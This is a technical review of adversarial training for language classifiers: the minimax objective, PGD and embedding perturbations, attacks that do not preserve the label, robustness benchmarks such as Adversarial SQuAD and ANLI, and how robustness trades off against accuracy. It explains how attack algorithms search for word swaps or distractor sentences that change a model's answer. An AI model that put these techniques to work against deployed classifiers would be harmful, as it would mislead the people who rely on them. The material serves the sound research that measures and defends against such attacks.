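# Adversarial training for language understanding: the minimax objective, ordinary accuracy and resistance to attack

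## The minimax objective and label-preserving perturbations of text

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model on deliberately difficult versions of its training data. For each example, an algorithm searches for the small change to the input that most increases the model's error, and the training step then adjusts the model to do better on the changed input. The change should not alter the correct answer. For example, a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after slight changes to its pixels. Researchers developed the technique for image classifiers, mainly to defend against attackers who change inputs to cause mistakes.

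Adversarial training usually makes image models less accurate on ordinary pictures, but it has often made language models more accurate on ordinary text. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) noted this contrast in *FreeLB* and studied adversarial training purely as a way to raise ordinary test scores. The same procedure can therefore be used to improve resistance to attack or ordinary accuracy, and improving one does not necessarily improve the other.

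### Standard risk and adversarial risk

Take a classifier with parameters $\theta$, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Its loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly it does on an input $x$ whose correct label is $y$, and is near zero when the model gives $y$ a probability near one. Ordinary training tries to lower the standard risk, which is the expected loss on unaltered inputs from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

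$$R_{\text{std}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

In practice an average over the training examples stands in for the expectation.

Adversarial training needs one more ingredient, a perturbation set $S(x)$ for each input: the altered versions of $x$ that the search may choose from. The adversarial risk is the expected value of the highest loss within that set, and training looks for the parameters that make it smallest:

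$$\min_\theta \; R_{\text{adv}}(\theta), \qquad R_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

This is the minimax objective. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard way to think about attacks on neural networks, and traced the idea to the statistician Abraham Wald. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the most damaging permitted input to a fixed model. The outer minimisation adjusts the model while holding those inputs fixed. Since $S(x)$ normally contains $x$ itself, adversarial risk is never lower than standard risk.

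If the adversarial risk is close to zero, almost no permitted change can fool the model, whichever algorithm an attacker uses. This guarantee covers only changes within $S(x)$, and it depends on the formula's assumption that the altered input $x'$ keeps the original label $y$.

### A worked example

A linear classifier with two input numbers is simple enough to solve by hand. Let the weights be $w = (3, 4)$, the input $x = (0.4, 0.2)$ and the true label $y = +1$, with no constant term. The margin, which is positive when the classifier is right, is

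$$m = y\,(w \cdot x) = 3(0.4) + 4(0.2) = 2$$

and the logistic loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m}) = 0.127$.

A perturbation $\delta$ with Euclidean (L2) length at most $e$ changes the margin by $w \cdot \delta$. The most harmful one points in the opposite direction to $w$, so $\delta = -e\,w/\lVert w \rVert = -e\,(0.6, 0.8)$. Since $w$ has length 5, this lowers the margin by $5e$.

| Size $e$ | Altered input | Margin | Loss |
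|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.40, 0.20) | 2.0 | 0.127 |
| 0.1 | (0.34, 0.12) | 1.5 | 0.201 |
| 0.4 | (0.16, −0.12) | 0 | 0.693 |

At $e = 0.4$ the input has reached the decision boundary, where the classifier gives each label a probability of one half.

To move the boundary further away, the outer minimisation has to turn the weight vector. Doubling both weights would double the margin to 4, but a perturbation would then lower the margin twice as fast, so the boundary would still be 0.4 away. A gradient step on this loss adds a multiple of the input to the weights. An ordinary step adds a multiple of (0.4, 0.2), which mostly lengthens $w$. A step on the altered input at $e = 0.4$ adds a multiple of (0.16, −0.12), which is at right angles to $w$, so a small step only turns it.

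Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked out the same case for a different perturbation set, in which every coordinate may move by up to $e$. The margin then falls by $e$ times the sum of the absolute weights, here $7e$. They also pointed out that this term is inside the loss, so its effect fades once the model classifies an example by a large margin, whereas an ordinary penalty on large weights remains however large the margin is.

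A neural network has no such formula for its worst case, and the usual substitute is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a perturbation $\delta_0$, often a random one, and repeats the step

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le e}\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g_t}{\lVert g_t \rVert}\right), \qquad g_t = \nabla_\delta L(\theta, x + \delta_t, y)$$

The gradient $g_t$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ moves the perturbation back to the nearest permitted point if the step left the set. In the linear example, with $e = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.06$ and a start at zero, the first step moves the perturbation to (−0.036, −0.048). The second increases its length to 0.12, which is over the limit, and the projection shortens it to (−0.06, −0.08), the exact answer. In a network the gradient changes from point to point,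 so the steps change direction and taking more of them helps. Each step requires a full forward and backward pass through the model.

PGD can find a high loss but can't prove that it is the highest, so an adversarial risk estimated this way is a lower bound. The evidence that this bound is close to the true value comes from experiments. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist. Zhu and colleagues similarly found that 100 random starts on a language model converged to almost the same value.

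### From text to vectors

So far we have assumed that an input is a list of numbers to which other numbers can be added. Text reaches that form in stages. A tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model stores an embedding for each token, a vector of typically several hundred numbers, and adds vectors that mark the token's position and the text span it belongs to. A many-layered network called an encoder then turns this sequence into new vectors that reflect each token's context.

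Training an encoder from scratch takes far more text than any single task provides, so BERT and RoBERTa, two encoders used in much of this research, are pretrained first. As Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) describe in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, pretraining selects 15% of the tokens in ordinary text, hides most of them, and trains the model to recover the originals. Fine-tuning then trains the pretrained model further on the labelled data of one task. When that paper appeared, researchers applied adversarial training to language models mostly during fine-tuning.

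The labelled data often come from GLUE. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, gathered nine English tasks into one benchmark, five of which matter most here:

- MNLI has 393,000 training pairs, and the model must decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither; one test section matches the genres of the training data and a "mismatched" one does not.
- RTE is a two-way version of the same problem (entailment or not) with only 2,500 training pairs.
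- CoLA contains 8,500 training sentences from the linguistics literature, which the model must sort into grammatical and ungrammatical, and its score is the Matthews correlation, where 0 means uninformed guessing and 1 is perfect.
- MRPC has 3,700 training pairs of news sentences, and the model must say whether the two mean the same; 68% of pairs do, so results usually include the F1 score (which balances missed pairs against false alarms) beside accuracy.
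- SST-2 has 67,000 training examples from film reviews for the model to label positive or negative.

Accuracy on unaltered test data, or clean accuracy, is the usual measure of how well a fine-tuned model generalises.

### Two kinds of perturbation set

Anyone defining a perturbation set for text has to decide what counts as a small change, because text cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. A pixel can go from 0.500 to 0.501, but even the smallest change to the word "film" produces a different word or a misspelling. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) point out in *Small Data, Big Noise* that the expression $x + \delta$ has no meaning when $x$ is a string of symbols. An attacker also cannot count on the change being invisible. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) observe in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different texts, unlike two images, are never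 truly indistinguishable.

One answer stays with real text. *S-GBT* (2026), a paper on proving that word swaps cannot change a classifier's answer, gives a typical definition. For a sentence of $N$ words, each word $w_i$ has a synonym set $\text{Syn}(w_i)$, made up of its $k$ nearest neighbours in an embedding space, and

$$S(x) = \{\langle w'_1, \dots, w'_N\rangle : w'_i \in \text{Syn}(w_i) \cup \{w_i\}\}$$

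The set is finite but large. With eight neighbours per word, a twenty-word sentence has $9^{20}$ variants, about $10^{19}$. The variants are discrete, so gradient steps cannot move smoothly from one to the next. Training on text altered in this way is called input-space training.

The alternative is embedding-space training, which leaves the tokens as they are and adds a continuous vector to their embeddings. If $X$ is the sequence of embeddings for a sentence, the perturbation set is a norm ball:

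$$S(X) = \{X + \delta : \lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon\}$$

PGD now works as it does for images, but the radius still has to be defined. Zhu and colleagues set one limit for the whole sentence, so the search may concentrate the entire perturbation on a single word. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), an experiment on the small text generator GPT-2, limits each token separately, to a radius of 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average embedding length, and uses ten PGD steps.

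This convenience sacrifices realism, because almost no point in the ball corresponds to any text. Zhu and colleagues call their embedding adversary strictly stronger than a text-based one, since it can make changes that words cannot. But it covers the text-based attack only if the ball is large enough to contain the embeddings of the substitute words, and a small ball may not be. Some edits lie outside the ball altogether. A typo, for example, can make the tokeniser split a word into different pieces, which changes the sequence of embeddings itself. Cohen and colleagues therefore replaced the norm ball with explicit lists of character edits when they wanted models to cope with misspellings.

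### When the label does not survive

A change is label-preserving if the correct label stays the same. The minimax objective takes this for granted, and with text a single word can break it. Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *TCAB*, a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks on text classifiers, give this pair:

> the acting is amateurish
>
> the acting is enthusiastic

A film-review classifier correctly labelled the first sentence negative. After an automatic attack swapped one word, the classifier correctly labelled the result positive, but the attack was counted as a success. Worse, training the model to keep the label "negative" for the second sentence would teach it that enthusiastic acting is a fault.

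Such cases are common. Asthana and colleagues had crowd workers judge 5,581 of the attacked texts and found that 67.6% kept their original label. The share was about 81% for abusive comments, which tend to remain insulting after an attack, but only 50.7% for sentences from SST-2, a dataset of film reviews. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, report that around 90% of automatically generated examples either change the meaning or mislead human readers. Part of the gap arises because they required at least four of five annotators to agree on the original label, whereas the TCAB figure uses the median of five ratings. Even by the more lenient TCAB measure, about half the attacked SST-2 sentences are unsuitable as training examples with their original labels.

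The filters that attacks use to preserve a text's meaning are unreliable. Some attacks use a language model to find replacement words that fit the context, but *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) points out that a word can fit the context and still change the meaning.

Even a change that preserves a text's meaning may change its correct label, depending on the task. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. The same problem arises in CoLA, a real dataset whose labels record only whether a sentence is grammatical. "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" is intelligible, but the extra "s" makes it ungrammatical. Wang and colleagues left CoLA out of their adversarial version of GLUE because it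 lacked well-defined automatic attacks.

The assumption that a perturbation preserves the label is even harder to test for norm balls around embeddings, since nobody can read a point between words and say what its label should be. Zhu and colleagues keep the perturbation small and assume that the prediction should not change. That is reasonable for a tiny radius, but it is a choice about how smooth the model should be, and nobody has checked it against human judgement.

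### Four measurements that share a name

Papers on this subject report gains in "robustness" that come from quite different measurements.

**Loss increase in embedding space** is the nearest to the training objective. It is the largest rise in loss that a search can find inside the norm ball:

$$\Delta L_{\max}(X, \epsilon) = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L(\theta, X + \delta, y) - L(\theta, X, y)$$

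Zhu and colleagues estimated it with 2,000 steps of PGD, on examples that all the models under comparison classified correctly. A low value means the model is locally smooth, but it is a poor guide to how many answers an attacker could change. In the linear example, a perturbation of 0.1 raised the loss by 0.074 without changing the answer. An input with a margin of only 0.1 reaches the boundary under a perturbation of 0.02, although its loss rises by just 0.049.

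**Accuracy under attack** is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after an attack algorithm has tried to alter each one. The attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs on which the attack changes the model's answer. Liu and colleagues cite a case in which BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews fell from 95.6% to 6.8%. If the attack tried only the reviews that BERT had classified correctly, its success rate was about 93%. Both measures depend on which changes the attack is allowed to make. Morris and colleagues tightened the limits of TextFooler, a well-known synonym attack, until human judges mostly agreed that the meaning survived. Its success rate against the same model dropped from over 80% to under 20%.

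**Accuracy on fixed hard datasets** is measured without searching for inputs that fool the model under test. For *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI), Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) showed people a passage and a target label and had them write hypotheses until a model got one wrong; other people then verified the label. Three rounds against successively stronger models yielded 3,200 test items. The hypotheses are new sentences rather than perturbed versions of old ones, and their difficulty depends partly on the models the writers were trying to fool. BERT scored zero on the first round's test set because the set consisted of its own mistakes, while RoBERTa, trained on the same data, scored 47.6%.

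In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) introduced Adversarial SQuAD, a reading comprehension test that adds a sentence to the end of each paragraph that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. For example, one model correctly named John Elway as the quarterback who was 38 in a particular Super Bowl. After a sentence was added about Jeff Dean playing in an invented "Champ Bowl", the model answered Jeff Dean instead. The average F1 score of sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36%. Jia and Liang chose the distracting sentence by querying the model, but they also built a version that adds one at random and needs no access to the model.

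Adversarial SQuAD exposes nearly the reverse of the weakness that small perturbations exploit. Jia and Liang call it overstability, meaning that the model does not respond when a few changed words change the meaning. Norm-ball training pushes a model to react less to small changes, so there is no obvious reason why it should help here. An improvement on Adversarial SQuAD would be an interesting empirical finding, but it would not directly test whether the minimax objective worked as intended.

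Adversarial GLUE draws on both approaches. Wang and colleagues ran attacks against BERT and RoBERTa models, kept examples that several of them misclassified, had people filter the results, and added human-written items. ELECTRA, another pretrained encoder, averaged 93.16 on GLUE and 41.69 on Adversarial GLUE. Because the test items are fixed, later models are tested on attacks designed for earlier ones.

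**Accuracy under distribution shift** is accuracy on data that differ from the training data for natural reasons, such as a different dialect or source. It is an average over a different population of texts, with no adversary or worst case. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) adds the condition that no data from the new distribution are available during training. The mismatched section of MNLI is a mild example of such a shift.

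The last two measurements overlap. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) notes that researchers have usually studied adversarial robustness separately from distribution shift, and suggests treating an attack as a shift to a distribution close to the original. ANLI has been used for both measurements. Liu and colleagues used it, with Adversarial SQuAD, to measure robustness to adversaries, while *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) count it among out-of-distribution test sets. A higher ANLI score after adversarial training may therefore reflect better inference on unfamiliar passages without indicating whether an attacker could still change the model's answer by swapping a word.

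## 2014–2018: From image perturbations to word embeddings

Adversarial examples first drew attention in image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a picture's pixels that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. They found such a change for every picture they tried, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals.

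They also added adversarial examples to the training data of a small network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Its test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with a penalty on large weights and about 1.3% with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The gain appeared only when they perturbed the outputs of each layer as well as the pixels, and the higher layers seemed to matter most. Each perturbation required a slow numerical search, which made larger experiments difficult.

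### The one-step gradient method

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single gradient calculation. Over a short distance the loss is roughly linear:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + g \cdot \delta, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

The perturbation that raises this approximation most depends on how one measures size. If no coordinate may move by more than $\epsilon$, every coordinate should move by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. If the limit is on Euclidean length, the perturbation points along the gradient, as in the linear example:

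$$\delta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(g) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \delta = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}$$

Goodfellow and colleagues used the first form, which they called the fast gradient sign method. The text methods below use the second, which amounts to a single PGD step from zero to the edge of the permitted set.

Their training objective averaged the ordinary loss and the loss on the perturbed input. They presented it as both a regulariser (a way to reduce overfitting) and a defence. On MNIST, it cut the test error of a network that already used dropout from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger version of the network overfitted slightly without adversarial training, and adding it reduced the error from 1.14% to an average of 0.78% over five runs.

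Adversarial training lowered the error on adversarial images from 89.4% to 17.9%. The test images came from the same one-step method as the training images, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the network would resist a longer search. The trained network's average confidence on the adversarial images it misclassified was still 81.4%.

### Perturbing the embeddings of a text

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, extended adversarial training to text by perturbing word embeddings. Their classifier was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one word at a time and updates a running summary of the text.

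1. **Normalise the embeddings.** From each word's embedding $v_k$, subtract the mean over the vocabulary and divide by the standard deviation, weighting every word by its frequency in the training data:
$$\bar{v}_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}$$
2. **Take the gradient.** Join the normalised embeddings of the text into one long vector $s$ and compute $g = \nabla_s \log p(y \mid s; \hat\theta)$, the direction in which the probability of the correct label rises fastest.
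3. **Scale it to length $\epsilon$ and reverse it,** so that the probability falls: $r_{\text{adv}} = -\epsilon\, g/\lVert g \rVert_2$.
4. **Add the adversarial loss.** Run the model again on $s + r_{\text{adv}}$ and minimise the ordinary loss plus
$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid s_n + r_{\text{adv},n}; \theta)$$

The hat on $\hat\theta$ marks a constant copy of the current parameters, which keeps the perturbation fixed during the update.

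Step 1 is necessary because the model learns its embeddings, whereas pixels have a fixed range. Without normalisation, training could make every embedding 100 times longer and shrink the next layer's weights to match. The predictions would stay the same, but a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ would have a hundredth of its former effect. Goodfellow and colleagues had met this problem when they perturbed hidden layers, where units with no upper limit on their output grew very large. Normalisation alone did not improve accuracy. On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, the error without adversarial training was 7.33% before normalisation and 7.39% after it.

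### The virtual adversarial version

The gradient in step 2 requires a label, and most text has none. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, had already solved this problem for images. Their method looks for the perturbation that most changes the model's own prediction, whether or not that prediction is right. It measures the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate:

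$$D(r) = \mathrm{KL}\big[p(\cdot \mid s; \hat\theta)\,\Vert\,p(\cdot \mid s + r; \hat\theta)\big] = \sum_y p(y \mid s; \hat\theta)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid s; \hat\theta)}{p(y \mid s+r; \hat\theta)}$$

The virtual adversarial perturbation maximises the divergence $D(r)$ subject to $\lVert r \rVert_2 \le \epsilon$. The virtual adversarial loss is the resulting divergence, averaged over labelled and unlabelled texts.

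The one-step method fails here, because $D$ has its minimum at $r = 0$ and its gradient there is zero. The direction has to come from the curvature instead. For small $r$,

$$D(r) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^{\top} H r$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $D$ at zero. Among perturbations of length $\epsilon$, this is largest along the dominant eigenvector of $H$, the direction in which $D$ curves most, and its value there is $\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\lambda_1$, with $\lambda_1$ the largest eigenvalue.

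Computing $H$ is out of the question. An average IMDB review has 239 words, and with 256 numbers per embedding the matrix would have about 3.7 billion entries. Power iteration finds the eigenvector without it. Starting from a random unit vector $d$, it repeatedly replaces $d$ with $Hd$, rescaled to length one; each multiplication stretches the part of $d$ that lies along the dominant eigenvector more than the rest. Because the gradient at zero vanishes, one gradient taken a tiny distance $\xi$ away supplies the product:

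$$Hd \approx \frac{\nabla_r D(r)\big|_{r=\xi d}}{\xi}$$

The algorithm moves the embeddings very slightly in a random direction, takes the gradient of the divergence there, and scales that gradient to length $\epsilon$.

The linear classifier from the previous section shows this at work. Its weights were (3, 4) and its margin 2, so it gives the correct label a probability of 0.881. For logistic regression $H = p(1-p)\,ww^{\top}$, which here is

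$$H = 0.105\begin{pmatrix} 9 & 12 \\ 12 & 16 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the starting vector (1, 0) by $H$ and rescaling gives the exact eigenvector, (0.6, 0.8), in one step. Starting from (−1, 0) gives (−0.6, −0.8). For $\epsilon = 0.1$, the quadratic approximation of the divergence is 0.0131 in both directions, but the true divergence is 0.0149 towards the decision boundary and 0.0116 away from it. The virtual perturbation may therefore make the model more confident in its answer, which an adversarial perturbation based on the correct label is designed to avoid.

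One step is exact here because $H$ has only one non-zero eigenvalue. The same is true of any smooth classifier with two labels, such as a sentiment classifier, because its prediction is a single probability. With more labels the approximation can be worse, but in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) found no benefit from further steps on a ten-class image task. The error was 14.18% with one step, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. They warned that other models and datasets might need more steps. With one step, the method takes at most three forward and backward passes per update.

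### Results on five text datasets

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow pretrained the LSTM as a language model on both labelled and unlabelled text, then trained it to classify. The baseline had the same pretraining and used dropout on the embeddings. They tuned each method's dropout rate, and $\epsilon$ where it applied, on held-out data. IMDB, Elec (Amazon reviews of electronics) and Rotten Tomatoes (short film-review snippets) are sentiment tasks. RCV1 sorts news articles into 55 topics, and DBpedia sorts Wikipedia pages into 14 categories.

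| Dataset | Labelled training texts | Unlabelled texts | Baseline error | Adversarial | Virtual adversarial | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 25,000 | 50,000 | 7.39% | 6.21% | 5.91% | 6.09% |
| Elec | 24,792 | 197,025 | 6.24% | 5.61% | 5.54% | 5.40% |
| RCV1 | 15,564 | 668,640 | 7.40% | 7.12% | 7.05% | 6.97% |
| DBpedia | 560,000 | none | 0.90% | 0.79% | 0.76% | not reported |
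| Rotten Tomatoes | 9,596 | 7,911,684 | 17.9% | 16.8% | 19.1% | 16.6% |

On IMDB, the best model made about 370 fewer mistakes in 25,000 test reviews and matched the previous best system, which used a more complex network.

Part of that gain came from the extra text, so the fair comparison is with random noise applied to the same reviews. With labelled reviews only, random noise gave an error of 7.20%, and perturbations in a chosen direction gave 6.21%. With unlabelled reviews added, the errors were 6.78% and 5.91%. Choosing the direction therefore reduced the error by roughly one percentage point in both cases. On DBpedia, which has no unlabelled text, noise gave 0.85% and adversarial training gave 0.79%, a difference of about 42 pages in 70,000.

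On Rotten Tomatoes, the virtual loss alone raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%. Miyato and colleagues suspected that the labelled snippets were too few and too short, at 20 words on average, so the loss on unlabelled text outweighed the supervised loss and training favoured stable predictions over correct ones. This is plausible, because a model that predicted the same thing for every text would have a virtual loss of zero. Each update also used 512 texts for the virtual loss and only 64 for the supervised one. But the failure seems to depend on the details of training. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) reimplemented the method in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, and in their version the virtual loss lowered the error on the same dataset from 17.36% to 14.26%.

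Adversarial training also changed the word embeddings. Language-model pretraining places "good" and "bad" close together because both can precede the same nouns. In the baseline, "good" was the fourth nearest neighbour of "bad"; after either kind of adversarial training, it was the 36th. The cosine distance between the two words rose from 0.361 to about 0.46, whereas random noise raised it only to 0.377.

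This happens because the loss is high when a small movement from "good" lands near "bad", and training can lower the loss by moving the two words apart. That partly answers the worry that a norm ball around an embedding may include points that deserve another label, because the embeddings are trainable and the model can move them until the ball no longer contains such points. How much this contributes to the lower error is unknown, because the evidence covers only a handful of words.

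### Why random noise is the weaker perturbation

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given one. Let $u$ be a random vector of length one in $d$ dimensions. The squares of its $d$ components sum to one and no direction is favoured, so the squared component along the gradient averages $1/d$, and its typical size is $1/\sqrt{d}$. A text of 128 tokens with 768 numbers each has

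$$d = 128 \times 768 = 98{,}304, \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \approx 0.003$$

To a first approximation, then, noise changes the loss about 0.3% as much as an adversarial perturbation of the same length, so it would have to be about 300 times longer to have the same effect. Half the time, noise lowers the loss.

*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that, in $d$ dimensions, random noise must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the distance to the decision boundary to change a classifier's answer, provided the boundary is not too curved. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to MNIST digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly, while much smaller adversarial changes reduced its accuracy to zero. Noise is also a poor substitute for adversarial examples in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on two kinds of pixel noise, and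 their error rates on adversarial images were 86.2% and 90.4%, compared with 17.9% after adversarial training.

The gap is even wider for the virtual loss. The average of $\tfrac{1}{2} r^{\top} H r$ over random directions is $\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2$ times the sum of the eigenvalues divided by $d$, whereas the virtual perturbation gives $\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\lambda_1$. With two labels, only one eigenvalue is non-zero, so the average for random noise is $1/d$ of the value for the virtual perturbation.

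Noise may still be a useful regulariser, because one can make it longer or give its loss more weight. In their 2015 experiments on MNIST, Miyato and colleagues tried noise of length 5 to 15 and virtual adversarial perturbations of length 1 to 3. Virtual adversarial training reduced the error from 1.11% to 0.64%, and the tuned noise achieved more than half of that reduction, reaching 0.84%. In 2017 Miyato and colleagues also tuned the weight of the noise loss and averaged nine random perturbations per update to make training steadier, but noise still did worse than virtual adversarial training. These experiments used small image networks, and later comparisons on pretrained language models were less one-sided.

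### A regulariser, and an attempt to make it readable

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow did not intend the text method as a defence. They reasoned that a perturbed embedding does not correspond to any word and that an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer. Their experiments therefore measured clean accuracy and the loss under embedding perturbations, and did not include attacks that altered words.

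Sato and colleagues tried to reconnect the perturbations with real words. For the word at position $t$, with embedding $w^{(t)}$, they took the ten nearest words in the vocabulary and computed a unit vector pointing towards each. The perturbation is a weighted sum of these directions:

$$r^{(t)} = \sum_{k} \alpha^{(t)}_k\, d^{(t)}_k, \qquad d^{(t)}_k = \frac{w_k - w^{(t)}}{\lVert w_k - w^{(t)} \rVert_2}$$

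One gradient step sets the weights $\alpha$, so a neighbour gets a large weight if moving towards it raises the loss quickly. The neighbour with the largest weight is the replacement word that the perturbation most resembles.

They expected the restriction to reduce accuracy, but it mostly did not. The error on IMDB was 6.08% with the restriction and 6.12% without it. The restriction lowered the error on Rotten Tomatoes from 15.84% to 14.24%, but raised it on DBpedia from 0.92% to 0.99%. Moving towards the single best neighbour instead of a blend of ten gave an error of 6.64% on IMDB, little better than the 6.74% from random noise. The blend therefore mattered, but moving along a blend of ten directions still does not produce the embedding of a real word.

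The restricted perturbations were much easier to interpret. In a grammar-checking task, the unrestricted method moved "practise" in a direction that most closely matched the misspelling "UNFORTUNETELY". The restricted method also produced actual adversarial texts. Replacing "this sorry movie" with "that sorry movie" changed a classifier's prediction from negative to positive.

Other directions led to words that would change the correct label. In a positive review, the method moved "better" towards "worse". In the grammar task, it moved the misused "practise" towards "play", which was the right correction, so a full substitution would have removed the error the model was supposed to detect.

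## 2018–2020: Why robustness can raise or lower ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training made image classifiers less accurate in the same period that it made text classifiers more accurate. Mądry and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour pictures in ten classes. Ordinary training gave 95.2% clean accuracy, while training against PGD gave 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. On MNIST, training against PGD lowered clean accuracy only from 99.2% to 98.8%. Very small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although ordinary training of the same networks worked.

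A lack of capacity cannot explain the CIFAR-10 result. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) pointed out that both networks classified every training image correctly. The adversarially trained network did so even under attack, but it still generalised worse than the other.

Comparisons between published models seemed to show the same conflict. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) attacked 18 classifiers for ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, and found that the more accurate ones were generally less robust. But those models also differed in architecture and training method. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) held the model fixed and varied only the number of training images. With ordinary training, more images lowered the test error but barely changed the attack success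 rate. Better accuracy therefore doesn't by itself make a model easier to attack, but training for robustness can still lower accuracy. A theory has to explain both why accuracy fell by eight points on CIFAR-10 and why it rose by about one point on film reviews.

### The gradient penalty inside the minimax objective

The argument for a gain starts from the linear approximation behind the one-step attack, $L(x) + g\cdot\delta$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Inserting the worst perturbation of length $\epsilon$, which points along $g$, gives

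$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta) \;\approx\; L(x) + \epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_2$$

For small $\epsilon$, minimising adversarial risk therefore amounts to minimising the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the size of the gradient. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) derived this form. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under $\ell_\infty$-Perturbation* (2024) states it for general ways of measuring the perturbation, which determine how the gradient is measured. For example, if every coordinate may move by up to $\epsilon$, the penalty is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

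A small gradient at a training example means the loss hardly changes for nearby inputs. The penalty discourages the model from fitting its training data with outputs that change sharply around individual examples. This helps if the correct answer also changes little between nearby inputs, which is an assumption about the task.

Random noise has a different effect. Suppose $\delta$ has length $\epsilon$ and a random direction in $d$ dimensions, and let $H$ now be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. Every direction is as likely as its opposite, so the first-order term averages to zero:

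$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[L(x+\delta)\big] \;\approx\; L(x) + g\cdot\mathbb{E}[\delta] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta^\top H\,\delta\big] \;=\; L(x) + \frac{\epsilon^2}{2d}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

The trace $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization* (2018) does the same expansion for any noise with mean zero, and *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) describes the term left by Gaussian noise as a uniform curvature penalty. An adversarial perturbation penalises a loss that rises steeply but linearly, whereas averaged noise does not.

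For the linear classifier with weights (3, 4) and margin 2, an adversarial perturbation of length $\epsilon = 0.1$ raises the loss by 0.074, while random noise of the same length raises it by only 0.007 on average. The loss gradient has length 0.596, so the first-order term predicts an adversarial rise of 0.060, and adding the curvature along the gradient brings the prediction to 0.073. Halving $\epsilon$ roughly halves the adversarial rise but cuts the noise rise to about a quarter, so the ratio between them grows as perturbations shrink.

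The expansion is exact only in the limit of small perturbations, but it describes trained image networks fairly well. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) found that training with an explicit gradient penalty gave results that closely matched those of training on adversarial examples. Training on multi-step PGD examples also gave much the same curves as training on one-step examples. Part of the reason may be that these methods flatten the loss surface. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) found that a gradient penalty and adversarial training each reduced normalised curvature more than a thousandfold compared with ordinary training, which makes a linear approximation much more accurate.

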